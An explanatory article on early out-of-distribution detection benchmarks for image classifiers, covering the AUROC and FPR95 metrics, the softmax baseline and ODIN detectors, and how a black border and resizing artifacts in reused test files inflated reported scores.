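# How early out-of-distribution detection benchmarks paired image datasets, and the low-level artifacts in them

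## Testing a classifier's ability to reject unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. For images, the model is usually a classifier, a neural network that assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list with no entry for "none of these". A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will therefore label a photograph of a kitchen as one of those ten, sometimes with high confidence. An OOD detector adds a step that decides whether to accept the classifier's answer for each image or flag the picture as unfamiliar. From 2017 to 2019, researchers mostly tested these detectors on pairs of public datasets. They trained a classifier on one small image collection, showed it pictures from another, and measured how well the detector told the two apart.

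Early papers presented the handling of unfamiliar inputs as a safety problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an agenda of five research problems about accidents, has a section on systems that encounter data unlike their training data. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody refers the case to a human. The section's goal was for a system to often perform well on the new data, and for there to be some signal when it performs badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is an attempt to supply that signal. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) cites the agenda on its first page and gives the same motivation,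 that classifiers "often fail silently".

### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A detector gives each image a detection score, and here a higher score means a more familiar image. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every image that scores below it. A test uses an in-distribution (ID) set of new images from the same source and classes as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) set of images from elsewhere. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, formally defines the task as deciding whether an image drawn from a mixture of two distributions, $P_X$ (ID) and $Q_X$ (OOD), came from $P_X$ or $Q_X$.

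Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier rejects unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that if one kind of image is far more common than the other, a detector that always guesses the common kind looks accurate. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, which trades off rejecting familiar images against accepting unfamiliar ones. Two other metrics became standard, and both can be computed by hand from ten invented scores.

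| Images | Detection scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.90, 0.60 |
| Five OOD images | 0.93, 0.70, 0.55, 0.50, 0.40 |

AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it has a simpler reading, which is the one to keep in mind:

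$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{ID}} > S_{\text{OOD}}),$$

the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image (a tie counts as half). With five images on each side there are 25 pairs to compare. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.97 each beat all five OOD images. The ones at 0.92 and 0.90 lose to the OOD image at 0.93 and beat the other four. The one at 0.60 beats three. That makes 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 wins, and 21/25 is an AUROC of 84%. Guessing at random gives 50%.

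FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is just low enough to accept at least 95% of the ID images. A lower FPR95 is better. In the toy set, four of the five ID images is only 80%, so the threshold has to accept all five, which puts it at 0.60. That threshold also accepts the OOD images with scores of 0.93 and 0.70, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

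A few odd images can change FPR95 much more than AUROC, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still accept a large share of OOD images. Suppose the weakest ID image had scored 0.45 instead of 0.60. It would outscore one OOD image instead of three, and AUROC would fall from 84% to 76%. The threshold would have to drop to 0.45, so four of the five OOD images would pass and FPR95 would double to 80%.

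FPR95 values are not always comparable across papers, because papers differ on which class they treat as positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID images as positive, as in the calculation above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a later attempt to standardize these tests, treats OOD images as positive. This doesn't change AUROC, but it makes FPR95 the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. In the toy set, that share is 60%, compared with 40% under the other convention.

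### The softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed about the simplest score one can read off a classifier, its highest class probability. The last layer of the network produces a number $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \max_i p_i(x).$$

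Nothing needs retraining, and the detector never sees an OOD image in advance.

The top class's probability can help detect unfamiliar images even though, as Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged, it is a bad measure of confidence. Because of the softmax exponential, modest changes in the logits change the probabilities a great deal. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class about 94%, and doubling all three gives it 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, assigned pure random noise to some digit with an average probability of 91%. Detection only needs a ranking, so noise that scores 91% can still be detected if real digits usually score higher.

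Hendrycks and Gimpel took the unfamiliar images for their tests from existing datasets. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the name "out-of-distribution detection" and says they reused datasets because earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers had often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small object photographs, they used photographs of 397 kinds of place from the SUN database, and Gaussian noise, which is images with random, normally distributed pixel values. For MNIST, they used handwritten characters (Omniglot), letters in printed typefaces (notMNIST), black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures, and two kinds of noise.

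| ID set | OOD set | AUROC (%) | Mean top probability on OOD images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10, black and white | 95 | 87 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99 | 83 |

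Seven of the nine pairs reach 90% or more, which counts as excellent under a rule of thumb that Hendrycks and Gimpel called debatable and imprecise. The MNIST detector separated Omniglot characters from digits better than it separated Gaussian noise, 96% against 90%, even though noise looks far less like a digit to a person than a handwritten character does. The CIFAR-100 detector also did slightly better on scenes than on noise. These gaps are only a few points wide and come from one network design per dataset, so they are weak evidence that the score doesn't necessarily track how unfamiliar an image's content looks to a person.

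In the same paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested text classifiers, sometimes taking the familiar and unfamiliar texts from one source. They trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other five as the OOD set. AUROC was 75%, compared with 94 to 95% when they trained on film reviews and tested on reviews from other datasets. Keeping to one source did not always make the task harder, since two similar hold-out tests on Reuters news stories gave 92% and 95%. For images, they reported only pairs of different datasets. Their only description of how they reduced the SUN photographs to CIFAR's size was "Images are resized when necessary."

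They advised later researchers to choose a variety of datasets and compare against the softmax score, and did not mean to set a standard benchmark. But image researchers adopted their format of treating one dataset as in-distribution and others as out-of-distribution.

### The source datasets

Most of the image tests in the following years drew on five collections.

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky, who built the dataset with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes it in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* as a labeled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures that other researchers had already scaled down to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 images therefore carry traces of whatever method those researchers used to shrink them.

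CIFAR-100 has the same origin, format and total number of images as CIFAR-10, but its 100 classes are narrower and have 600 images each. They include forest, mountain, sea, castle and skyscraper, so some scene photographs show classes that a CIFAR-100 classifier was trained on.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains over 600,000 digits that Netzer, Wang and colleagues cropped from Google Street View pictures for *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011). In the version that resembles MNIST, every digit fills a 32 by 32 pixel image. Netzer and colleagues reported that the original digits were 9 to 403 pixels tall, with a median of 28, so a large share of the crops had to be enlarged.

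LSUN is a set of much larger photographs. Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) gathered them through Google Images search, kept only those with a shorter side above 256 pixels, and labeled them using human workers and neural networks. The full set has about a million or more images for each of 10 scene and 20 object categories. The OOD tests used its test set of 10,000 scene images.

TinyImageNet began as the "Tiny ImageNet Challenge", which Stanford CS231n's *Course Project* page offered to students who could not think of a project of their own. It is a smaller version of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. TinyImageNet has 200 object classes, and its images are 64 by 64 pixels. *DANCE* (2024), a paper on condensing training sets, gives the dataset's size as 100,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images.

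A CIFAR classifier of this kind takes 32 by 32 pixel images. SVHN images are already that size, but LSUN and TinyImageNet images are larger, so researchers have to crop or shrink them first, as Liang and colleagues did for ODIN.

### New content and new appearance

Two datasets can differ in what their pictures show and in how the pictures look. For example, a classifier that sorts street photographs into cars, buses and trucks might be trained only on pictures taken during the day.

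A classifier trained on daytime photos that include cars but no bicycles can face two kinds of unfamiliar image. A photo of a bicycle at noon is an example of semantic shift, because it shows something, here an object class, that was absent from training. A photo of a car at midnight is an example of covariate shift, because the class is the same but the pixels are darker and the contrast is different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses the change from day to night as its example. A change of camera, file compression or resizing method is a covariate shift too. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so a test image can have either or both.

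In practice, a change in the mix of classes is hard to separate from a change in the mix of pixels. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that the first also causes the second, since bicycles don't look like cars. Low-level statistics are properties such as the mean brightness of an image, the variance of its pixel values, or its smoothness (how little neighbouring pixels differ), which a few lines of code can compute without recognizing any object. Mean brightness, for example, separates midnight from noon almost perfectly but is little help in separating bicycles from cars.

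Suppose a benchmark uses cars photographed by day as the ID set and bicycles photographed by night as the OOD set. A detector that only averages the pixels would reach an AUROC near 100%, so it would appear to be very good at telling bicycles from cars. If the bicycles were also photographed by day, its AUROC would fall to around 50%.

The dataset pairs had the same weakness in principle. SUN scenes differ from CIFAR-10 objects in content, but also in where the pictures came from and in what processing they went through. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argued that low-level statistics are enough to tell noise, scenes or house numbers from CIFAR-10, and that the field might only be getting better at spotting the quirks of particular datasets. (They also held that a detector ought to ignore changes of camera or compression, which is a separate dispute.)

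AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether a detector recognized new content or image artifacts. A detector could reach an AUROC of 95% by recognizing kitchens as unfamiliar or by detecting that the kitchen images were badly resized. Distinguishing these explanations requires altering the pixels without changing the content, or testing new content whose images were collected and processed in the same way as the training images.

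## How the paired test sets were made and what scores they gave, 2017 to 2019

For their 2017 paper on the ODIN detector, Liang and colleagues made seven out-of-distribution test sets to pair with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, five from photographs and two from random numbers. Other researchers downloaded the five photographic sets and used them for years, so any mistake in how Liang's team cropped and shrank the photographs affected the scores in many papers.

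### Seven recipes

| Test set | Starting material | Operation | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | TinyImageNet test images | Cut a random 32 by 32 patch from each | 10,000 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | The same images | Downsample each to 32 by 32 | 10,000 |
| LSUN (crop) | LSUN test photographs of scenes | Cut a random 32 by 32 patch from each | 10,000 |
| LSUN (resize) | The same photographs | Downsample each to 32 by 32 | 10,000 |
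| iSUN | A subset of the SUN scene photographs | Downsample each to 32 by 32 | 8,925 |
| Gaussian noise | Random numbers | Draw every colour value from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clip it to the range 0 to 1 | 10,000 |
| Uniform noise | Random numbers | Draw every colour value evenly from 0 to 1 | 10,000 |

Cropping and downsampling to 32 by 32 pixels give very different pictures. A crop covers a quarter of a TinyImageNet picture and might contain most of an animal. The LSUN team released its scene photographs at 256 pixels along the shorter side, so a crop covers at most 1/64 of the scene and might show only a piece of wall. Downsampling keeps the whole picture, but it halves the width and height of a TinyImageNet picture and reduces the shorter side of an LSUN photograph to an eighth of its length.

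Liang and colleagues wrote that they downsampled the images, but they did not name the operation or explain how they turned rectangular LSUN photographs into squares. Downsampling can mean several operations. For example, a program could keep every eighth pixel in each direction or average each 8-by-8 block into one pixel, and the two results have different fine texture.

Liang's code release, *ODIN: Out-of-Distribution Detector for Neural Networks*, has no code for cropping or shrinking images. Its programs only load images, compute detection scores and calculate the metrics, and its instructions link to the five photographic sets as finished downloads. The noise sets have no files because the code generates new random images for every test. Dadalto, in *Dataset Card for LSUN (c) for OOD Detection*, a page for a later copy of the LSUN crops on the sharing site Hugging Face, credits the ODIN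 team but lists the licence as unknown and does not explain how the team prepared the files. Readers therefore have to infer the resizing method from the pixels.

### How ODIN scores an image

ODIN works with a classifier that is already trained. It starts from the softmax score of Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline and makes two changes. The first, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

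$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}.$$

The code release uses $T = 1000$ throughout. Dividing the logits by such a large number makes all the class probabilities nearly equal, and it also changes how the images rank. Suppose there are three classes, and one image has logits of 5, 3 and −4 while another has 5, 2 and 2. At $T = 1$ their top probabilities are 88% and 91%, so the second image looks more familiar. At $T = 1000$ they are 33.46% and 33.40%, so the first image looks more familiar.

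The ordinary softmax score depends mostly on the gap between the logits of the top class and its closest rivals, while the high-temperature score depends on the average gap between the top class and all the others. Liang and colleagues found that this average gap was larger for CIFAR images than for OOD images. The logits of the other classes also varied more for CIFAR images. A photograph of a dog, for example, gave a fairly high logit for "cat". This variation lowers the ordinary softmax score of CIFAR images, but a high temperature nearly removes the effect.

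The second change is a small adjustment to the image itself. ODIN shifts every colour value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the score of the predicted class, and then runs the classifier again:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. The largest $\varepsilon$ that Liang and colleagues tried was 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The adjustment raises the logarithm of the score by approximately $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. That sum tended to be larger for CIFAR images, so their scores rose more, which widened the gap between the two groups.

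Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ for each OOD set using 1,000 images from that set. This gave their detector an advantage it would not have on inputs nobody had anticipated.

### What ODIN scored

The next table gives FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution, for a DenseNet classifier. Each cell lists the softmax baseline's score first and ODIN's second.

| OOD set | CIFAR-10 as ID set (%) | CIFAR-100 as ID set (%) |
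|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 34.7 → 4.3 | 67.8 → 17.3 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 40.8 → 7.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 |
| LSUN (crop) | 39.3 → 8.7 | 69.4 → 17.6 |
| LSUN (resize) | 33.6 → 3.8 | 83.3 → 44.0 |
| iSUN | 37.2 → 6.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 → 0.0 | 88.3 → 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 0.2 |

On CIFAR-10 versus LSUN (resize), ODIN cut the share of LSUN images wrongly accepted as CIFAR-10 (FPR95) from about a third to 3.8%, and raised AUROC from 95.4% to 99.2%. The gains were smaller with a second network design, Wide ResNet, where FPR95 fell from 35.0% to 17.6% on the same pair.

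The softmax baseline accepted 95.4% of the Gaussian noise images (bottom right cell), more than of any set of real photographs. This is odd, because noise should be about the easiest thing to tell from a photograph, and a few lines of code that compare neighbouring pixels could do it. A low score on noise therefore doesn't mean that the noise was subtle, since a classifier can fail on a set that is easy to separate in principle.

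AUROC for that pair was 81.8%, even though FPR95 was 95.4%. Both figures are possible if the noise images all get nearly the same score, with about four in five CIFAR-100 images scoring higher and the rest lower. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-100 images would then also accept almost all of the noise.

ODIN's 0.2% on this pair is less secure than it looks. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, proposed a detector with no settings to tune and compared it with older ones over repeated training runs. Full results are in their *Supplementary Material to "Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity"* (2020). It gives accuracy, averaging the share of ID images accepted (95%) and the share of OOD images rejected, which converts to

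$$\text{FPR95} = 1.95 - 2 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

By that conversion, their DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100 accepted virtually all Gaussian noise under the softmax baseline and about 40% of it under ODIN, even with ODIN's settings tuned on noise. The ODIN figure had a standard deviation of almost 40 points across runs, so whether a classifier rejects noise seems to depend heavily on chance differences in training.

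### A black frame around the crops

Faulty resizing cannot explain ODIN's low error on the crop sets, because cropping doesn't shrink the image. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, ODIN's error was far lower on the crops (about 17%) than on the resized images (about 44%). Liang and colleagues suggested that the crops differ more from CIFAR pictures because the crops show only local detail.

A black frame two pixels wide around the cropped images in the released files explains much of the gap. Techapanurak and colleagues noticed the frame and were at first unsure whether it was intentional. In the *Supplementary Material* they noted that the files measure 36 by 36 pixels instead of 32 by 32, and concluded that the frame was probably a mistake.

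The frame almost certainly affected the original results. The *ODIN* code release loads the files without trimming them, and its DenseNet can process a 36-pixel image without an error. The network reduces such an image to a 9 by 9 grid, then averages an 8 by 8 block of it and ignores the leftover row and column. The sample result in the release's instructions for CIFAR-10 versus TinyImageNet (crop) has an FPR95 of 34.8% for the baseline and 4.3% for ODIN, nearly the same as the paper's 34.7% and 4.3%.

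Techapanurak and colleagues cut off the frame and tested the detectors on the images with and without it. These are ODIN's results with DenseNet, converted to FPR95 and rounded.

| ID set | OOD photographs | Crop with frame (%) | Crop without frame (%) | Resize (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 6 | 17 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 25 | 48 | 46 |
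| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 27 | 48 | 42 |

Without the frame, the crops were no easier than the resized images in any of the four rows. The small differences between the last two columns may be due to chance, since some averages have standard deviations of 8 points or more. But on CIFAR-100, removing the frame added more than 20 points for both photograph collections, which is close to the whole advantage the crops had in the ODIN paper.

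Clean crops were still fairly easy to distinguish from CIFAR-10 images using a CIFAR-10 classifier. ODIN accepted 17% of the TinyImageNet crops as CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 46% for the softmax baseline, and its AUROC was 96.7%. The frame and bad resizing can't explain this result. New content might, but the crops also differ in processing, since CIFAR pictures are whole photographs scaled down and each crop is only a fragment of a larger picture.

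The frame did not help every detector, since an artifact helps only if it moves the detector's score in the right direction. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presented a detector that measures how far an image's activations inside the network lie from the average activations of each class. The detector is usually called Mahalanobis, after the distance it uses. In the DenseNet tests on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on TinyImageNet crops was 94.5% with the frame and 97.4% without it. On LSUN crops it was 89.1% with the frame and 93.6% without it. The *Supplementary Material* says that a frame makes the task easier "without a doubt", but its own table shows the opposite for this detector.

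### Who reused the files

Reusing the files saved work because they were free, one command fetched each set, and the resized images were already the right size for a CIFAR classifier. Authors could also compare a new detector's scores with ODIN's in a table. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) took the images for *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* from ODIN's repository for this reason, writing that testing on the same random crops kept the comparison fair. Their reason was sensible, but reusing the files also meant that nobody had to open the original photographs again, and a flaw in the first set of files stayed there.

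*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor) was among the first papers to reuse the test sets, in February 2018. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, a second copy of the ODIN repository appeared under Facebook Research's account that month, and other users had copied it 102 times by July 2024.

DeVries and Taylor gave the classifier an extra output, a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, a low $c$ mixes more of the correct answer into the prediction but adds a penalty of $-\log c$, so the network does best by lowering $c$ only on images that it would otherwise get wrong. After training, $c$ can serve as the detection score. They tested the method with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, as Liang and colleagues had, and also with SVHN.

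House numbers were much easier to separate from the ODIN sets than CIFAR-10 objects were. With a DenseNet trained on SVHN, the softmax baseline accepted 6.0% of LSUN (resize) images and the learned confidence accepted 1.0%. With CIFAR-10, the figures were 38.6% and 30.7%. The order of difficulty also changed with the ID set. Using the learned confidence, the SVHN classifier accepted more LSUN crops than resized LSUN images (14.0% against 1.0%), while the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted fewer (19.6% against 30.7%). The difficulty of each set therefore depends on the ID set it is paired with.

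DeVries and Taylor also pooled the five photographic sets into one, called All Images. They thought this was the closest to real use, since one threshold has to work for every source. This is harder than choosing a threshold for each set. But all the images came from one team's files, and that team had downsampled three of the five sets, so a detector that responded to a shared trace of the processing could do well on much of the pool.

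Other papers followed with variations on the same pairs:

- Lee and colleagues (2018) used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the ID set. They tested each against TinyImageNet (resize) and LSUN (resize), and paired SVHN with the CIFAR sets as well.
- Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-Out Classifiers*, trained five classifiers, each with some of the CIFAR classes playing the part of unfamiliar images. They tuned their settings on iSUN and tested on the crop and resize sets.
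- Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, paired both CIFAR sets with all five photographic sets in August 2019.
- Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-Distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID sets in December 2019, again with the crop and resize files among the OOD sets.

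Scores on these pairs soon became nearly perfect. On CIFAR-100 versus TinyImageNet (resize) with DenseNet, Yu and Aizawa reported an FPR95 of 43.1% for ODIN, 20.6% for the five-classifier ensemble and 1.9% for their own method. Their method's FPR95 was at most 1.9% on all twenty combinations of ID set, OOD set and network they tried.

Part of that drop comes from a change in the task. Yu and Aizawa attached two classifiers to one network and trained them to disagree on unlabelled images, then treated disagreement as a sign that an image was unfamiliar. The unlabelled images were the test images, ID and OOD mixed, except for 1,000 of each held back for tuning. A network trained on that mixture could learn any difference between the two sets, including a black frame. Yu and Aizawa also used the crop sets as "non-food" images for a food classifier, and FPR95 on the TinyImageNet crops fell from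 ODIN's 48.2% to 0.1%. Unless they removed the frame first, it may explain much of this improvement.

They said researchers considered the resized sets harder than the crops because the resized pictures show full objects. The frame tests suggest that, at least for ODIN, much of the difference came from a border two pixels wide.

### Scores that were too good

Yu and Aizawa acknowledged a small overlap between the classes in the ID and OOD sets, but kept the setting so that their results would be comparable. CIFAR-10 has cat and dog classes, and TinyImageNet includes several kinds of cat and breeds of dog. A detector that used only the content of images should accept at least some of those pictures as in-distribution, so a near-zero FPR95 is suspicious.

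Mahmood and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 0.0% on CIFAR-10 versus TinyImageNet (resize), LSUN (resize) and iSUN for two of the three versions of their detector. Their method uses no classifier or class labels. A network learns, at ten levels of added noise, in which direction and how steeply the probability of an image rises, and a second model learns which combinations of steepness are normal for the ID set. On CIFAR-10 versus SVHN, FPR95 ranged from 4.1% to 11.4% across the three versions. SVHN was harder than TinyImageNet even though its house numbers don't overlap with CIFAR-10's classes, which should make it easier to separate by content. This strongly suggests that something other than content separated the resized sets from CIFAR-10, but it doesn't identify what.

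Techapanurak and colleagues added other sources to the usual sets, including Food-101, which contains photographs of dishes and which they resized to 32 by 32 pixels themselves. CIFAR-10 has no food class, but in their DenseNet tests on CIFAR-10, all four detectors had a lower AUROC on Food-101 than on any other set of photographs.

| Detector | AUROC on LSUN (resize) (%) | AUROC on Food-101 (%) |
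|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 98.4 | 92.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.0 | 80.4 |
| Techapanurak and colleagues' cosine score | 99.2 | 94.0 |

On LSUN (resize), the Mahalanobis detector scored slightly higher than ODIN, but on photographs of food it did worse than the plain softmax score. This comparison can't isolate the effect of resizing, because food photographs may resemble CIFAR-10 pictures in colour or framing in a way that scenes do not. It does show that a score of 99% on the ODIN files was a poor predictor of scores on other photographs, and that the choice of files could change which detector scored best.

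Some researchers were already using a wider range of test sets. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) tested CIFAR classifiers on two kinds of noise, computer-generated blobs, close-ups of textures, SVHN, two collections of scenes, and the other CIFAR dataset. Processing artifacts are much less likely to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, because both came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Their method also trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of outlier images. For the CIFAR experiments, these outliers also came from 80 Million Tiny Images and had gone through the same kind of shrinking as the ID images, so the network could not learn to reject them just by recognizing a different resizing method.

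## What resizing and synthetic noise do to pixel statistics

When a program shrinks an LSUN photograph from 256 pixels to 32, one new pixel replaces each 8 by 8 block of old ones. How the program computes that pixel hardly changes what the picture shows, but it changes how much neighbouring pixels differ, and a detector can use those differences.

### How a program shrinks an image

The four common resizing methods are nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos interpolation, and all follow the same steps. The program lays the centres of the new pixels over the old image. For each new pixel, it uses a function called a kernel to convert the horizontal and vertical distances to each nearby old pixel into two weights, then multiplies them to get that old pixel's weight. It scales the weights to sum to one, adds up the weighted brightness values, and rounds the result to a whole brightness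 level.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, give the four kernels, where $s$ is the distance in pixels:

- Nearest-neighbour: $u(s) = 1$ if $|s| < 0.5$, and 0 otherwise. The new pixel is a copy of the closest old one.
- Bilinear: $u(s) = \max(1 - |s|, 0)$, a triangle that reaches one pixel to each side.
- Bicubic: a smooth curve that reaches two pixels to each side. It equals $(\alpha+2)|s|^3 - (\alpha+3)|s|^2 + 1$ up to a distance of 1, and $\alpha(|s|^3 - 5|s|^2 + 8|s| - 4)$ from 1 to 2. The constant $\alpha$ is usually −0.5, −0.75 or −1, which makes the outer weights slightly negative.
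- Lanczos: $u(s) = \mathrm{sinc}(s)\,\mathrm{sinc}(s/n)$ for $|s| < n$, where $\mathrm{sinc}(s) = \sin(\pi s)/(\pi s)$ and $n$ is usually 2 or 3.

Used unmodified, these kernels compute each new pixel from only a few old ones, however large the image is. In an eightfold reduction, the centre of a new pixel falls midway between the fourth and fifth old pixels of its block along each axis. Nearest-neighbour copies one of the four pixels around that point (libraries differ in how they break the tie), while bilinear averages all four and ignores the other 60 in the block. The problem is worse with an odd reduction factor, because the new centre lands exactly on an old pixel and all four kernels copy that pixel.

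Antialiasing blurs the image before sampling to remove detail too fine for the new grid. A program can do this by stretching the kernel. If the image shrinks by a factor $r$, an old pixel at distance $d$ gets a weight of $u(d/r)$ instead of $u(d)$. For an eightfold reduction, a stretched bilinear kernel covers 16 old pixels along each axis, bicubic covers 32, and Lanczos with $n = 3$ covers 48. A cruder method, which libraries call a box or area filter, averages each block of old pixels.

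Whether a program stretches the kernel depends on the library. Parmar and colleagues compared these versions:

| Library | Function | Antialiases by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow 8.0.1 | `Image.resize` with bilinear, bicubic or Lanczos | Yes |
| torchvision | `transforms.Resize`, a wrapper around Pillow | Yes |
| OpenCV 4.5.5 | `cv2.resize` | No |
| PyTorch 1.9 | `F.interpolate` | No |
| TensorFlow 2.0 | Its resizing function | No, but there is an option to turn it on |

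MXNet 1.8 used OpenCV's code and Keras 2.6 used TensorFlow's, so each behaved like the library whose code it used. The area filter adapted to the reduction factor in every library that offered it. Defaults can change between releases, so the table is a guide only to the versions named. But it does show that a reader can't tell from the word "bilinear" alone how an image was resized. When Parmar and colleagues shrank a drawing of a circle eightfold, the bilinear results from OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow looked much more like nearest-neighbour sampling than like Pillow's bilinear.

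Parmar and colleagues were mainly concerned with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score for programs that generate images. FID runs two sets of pictures through a trained network, Inception, and compares the mean and covariance of the network's internal features. Two identical sets score 0. Parmar and colleagues shrank real photographs of faces from 1,024 pixels to 299 in several ways and compared each version with Pillow's bicubic version of the same photographs. Pillow's bilinear scored 0.6, the PyTorch and TensorFlow bilinear functions each scored about 4.3, and nearest-neighbour scored 7.4. Artificial faces from StyleGAN2, a strong generator, scored 3.0 against the real ones, which is lower than the scores for real faces resized with PyTorch bilinear, TensorFlow bilinear or nearest-neighbour.

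These numbers show that a network trained to recognize objects can respond strongly to how an image was resized. They don't apply directly to the ODIN sets, because Inception is not a CIFAR classifier and the reduction factor here was only about 3.4.

### How much fine texture survives

A simple model shows the effect on pixel values. Treat each pixel of the large photograph as a local mean plus fine texture, where the texture is random, independent from pixel to pixel, and has variance $v$. If a new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones with weights $w_i$, the texture variance that remains is

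$$v \sum_i w_i^2.$$

Nearest-neighbour has a single weight of 1, so all of $v$ remains. Averaging an 8 by 8 block uses 64 weights of 1/64, which leaves $64 \times (1/64)^2 = 1/64$ of $v$. Bilinear without antialiasing uses four weights of 1/4 and leaves $v/4$. The same calculation for the other methods gives the share of the texture variance that survives an eightfold reduction:

| Method | Without antialiasing (%) | With antialiasing (%) |
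|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 100 | – |
| Bilinear | 25 | 0.7 |
| Bicubic ($\alpha = -0.5$) | 41 | 1.0 |
| Lanczos ($n = 3$) | 62 | 1.2 |
| Block average | – | 1.6 |

Without antialiasing, the more sophisticated kernels keep more texture than bilinear does. They average less because they put more weight on the closest pixels and negative weight on some of those further out. Choosing bicubic over bilinear therefore makes the problem slightly worse by this measure, though the choice of kernel matters far less than whether the kernel is stretched.

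The difference between neighbouring pixels follows from this. Let two neighbouring new pixels have local means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and let each keep a share $k$ of the texture variance. If the two draw on separate old pixels, the expected squared difference between them is

$$(\mu_A - \mu_B)^2 + 2kv.$$

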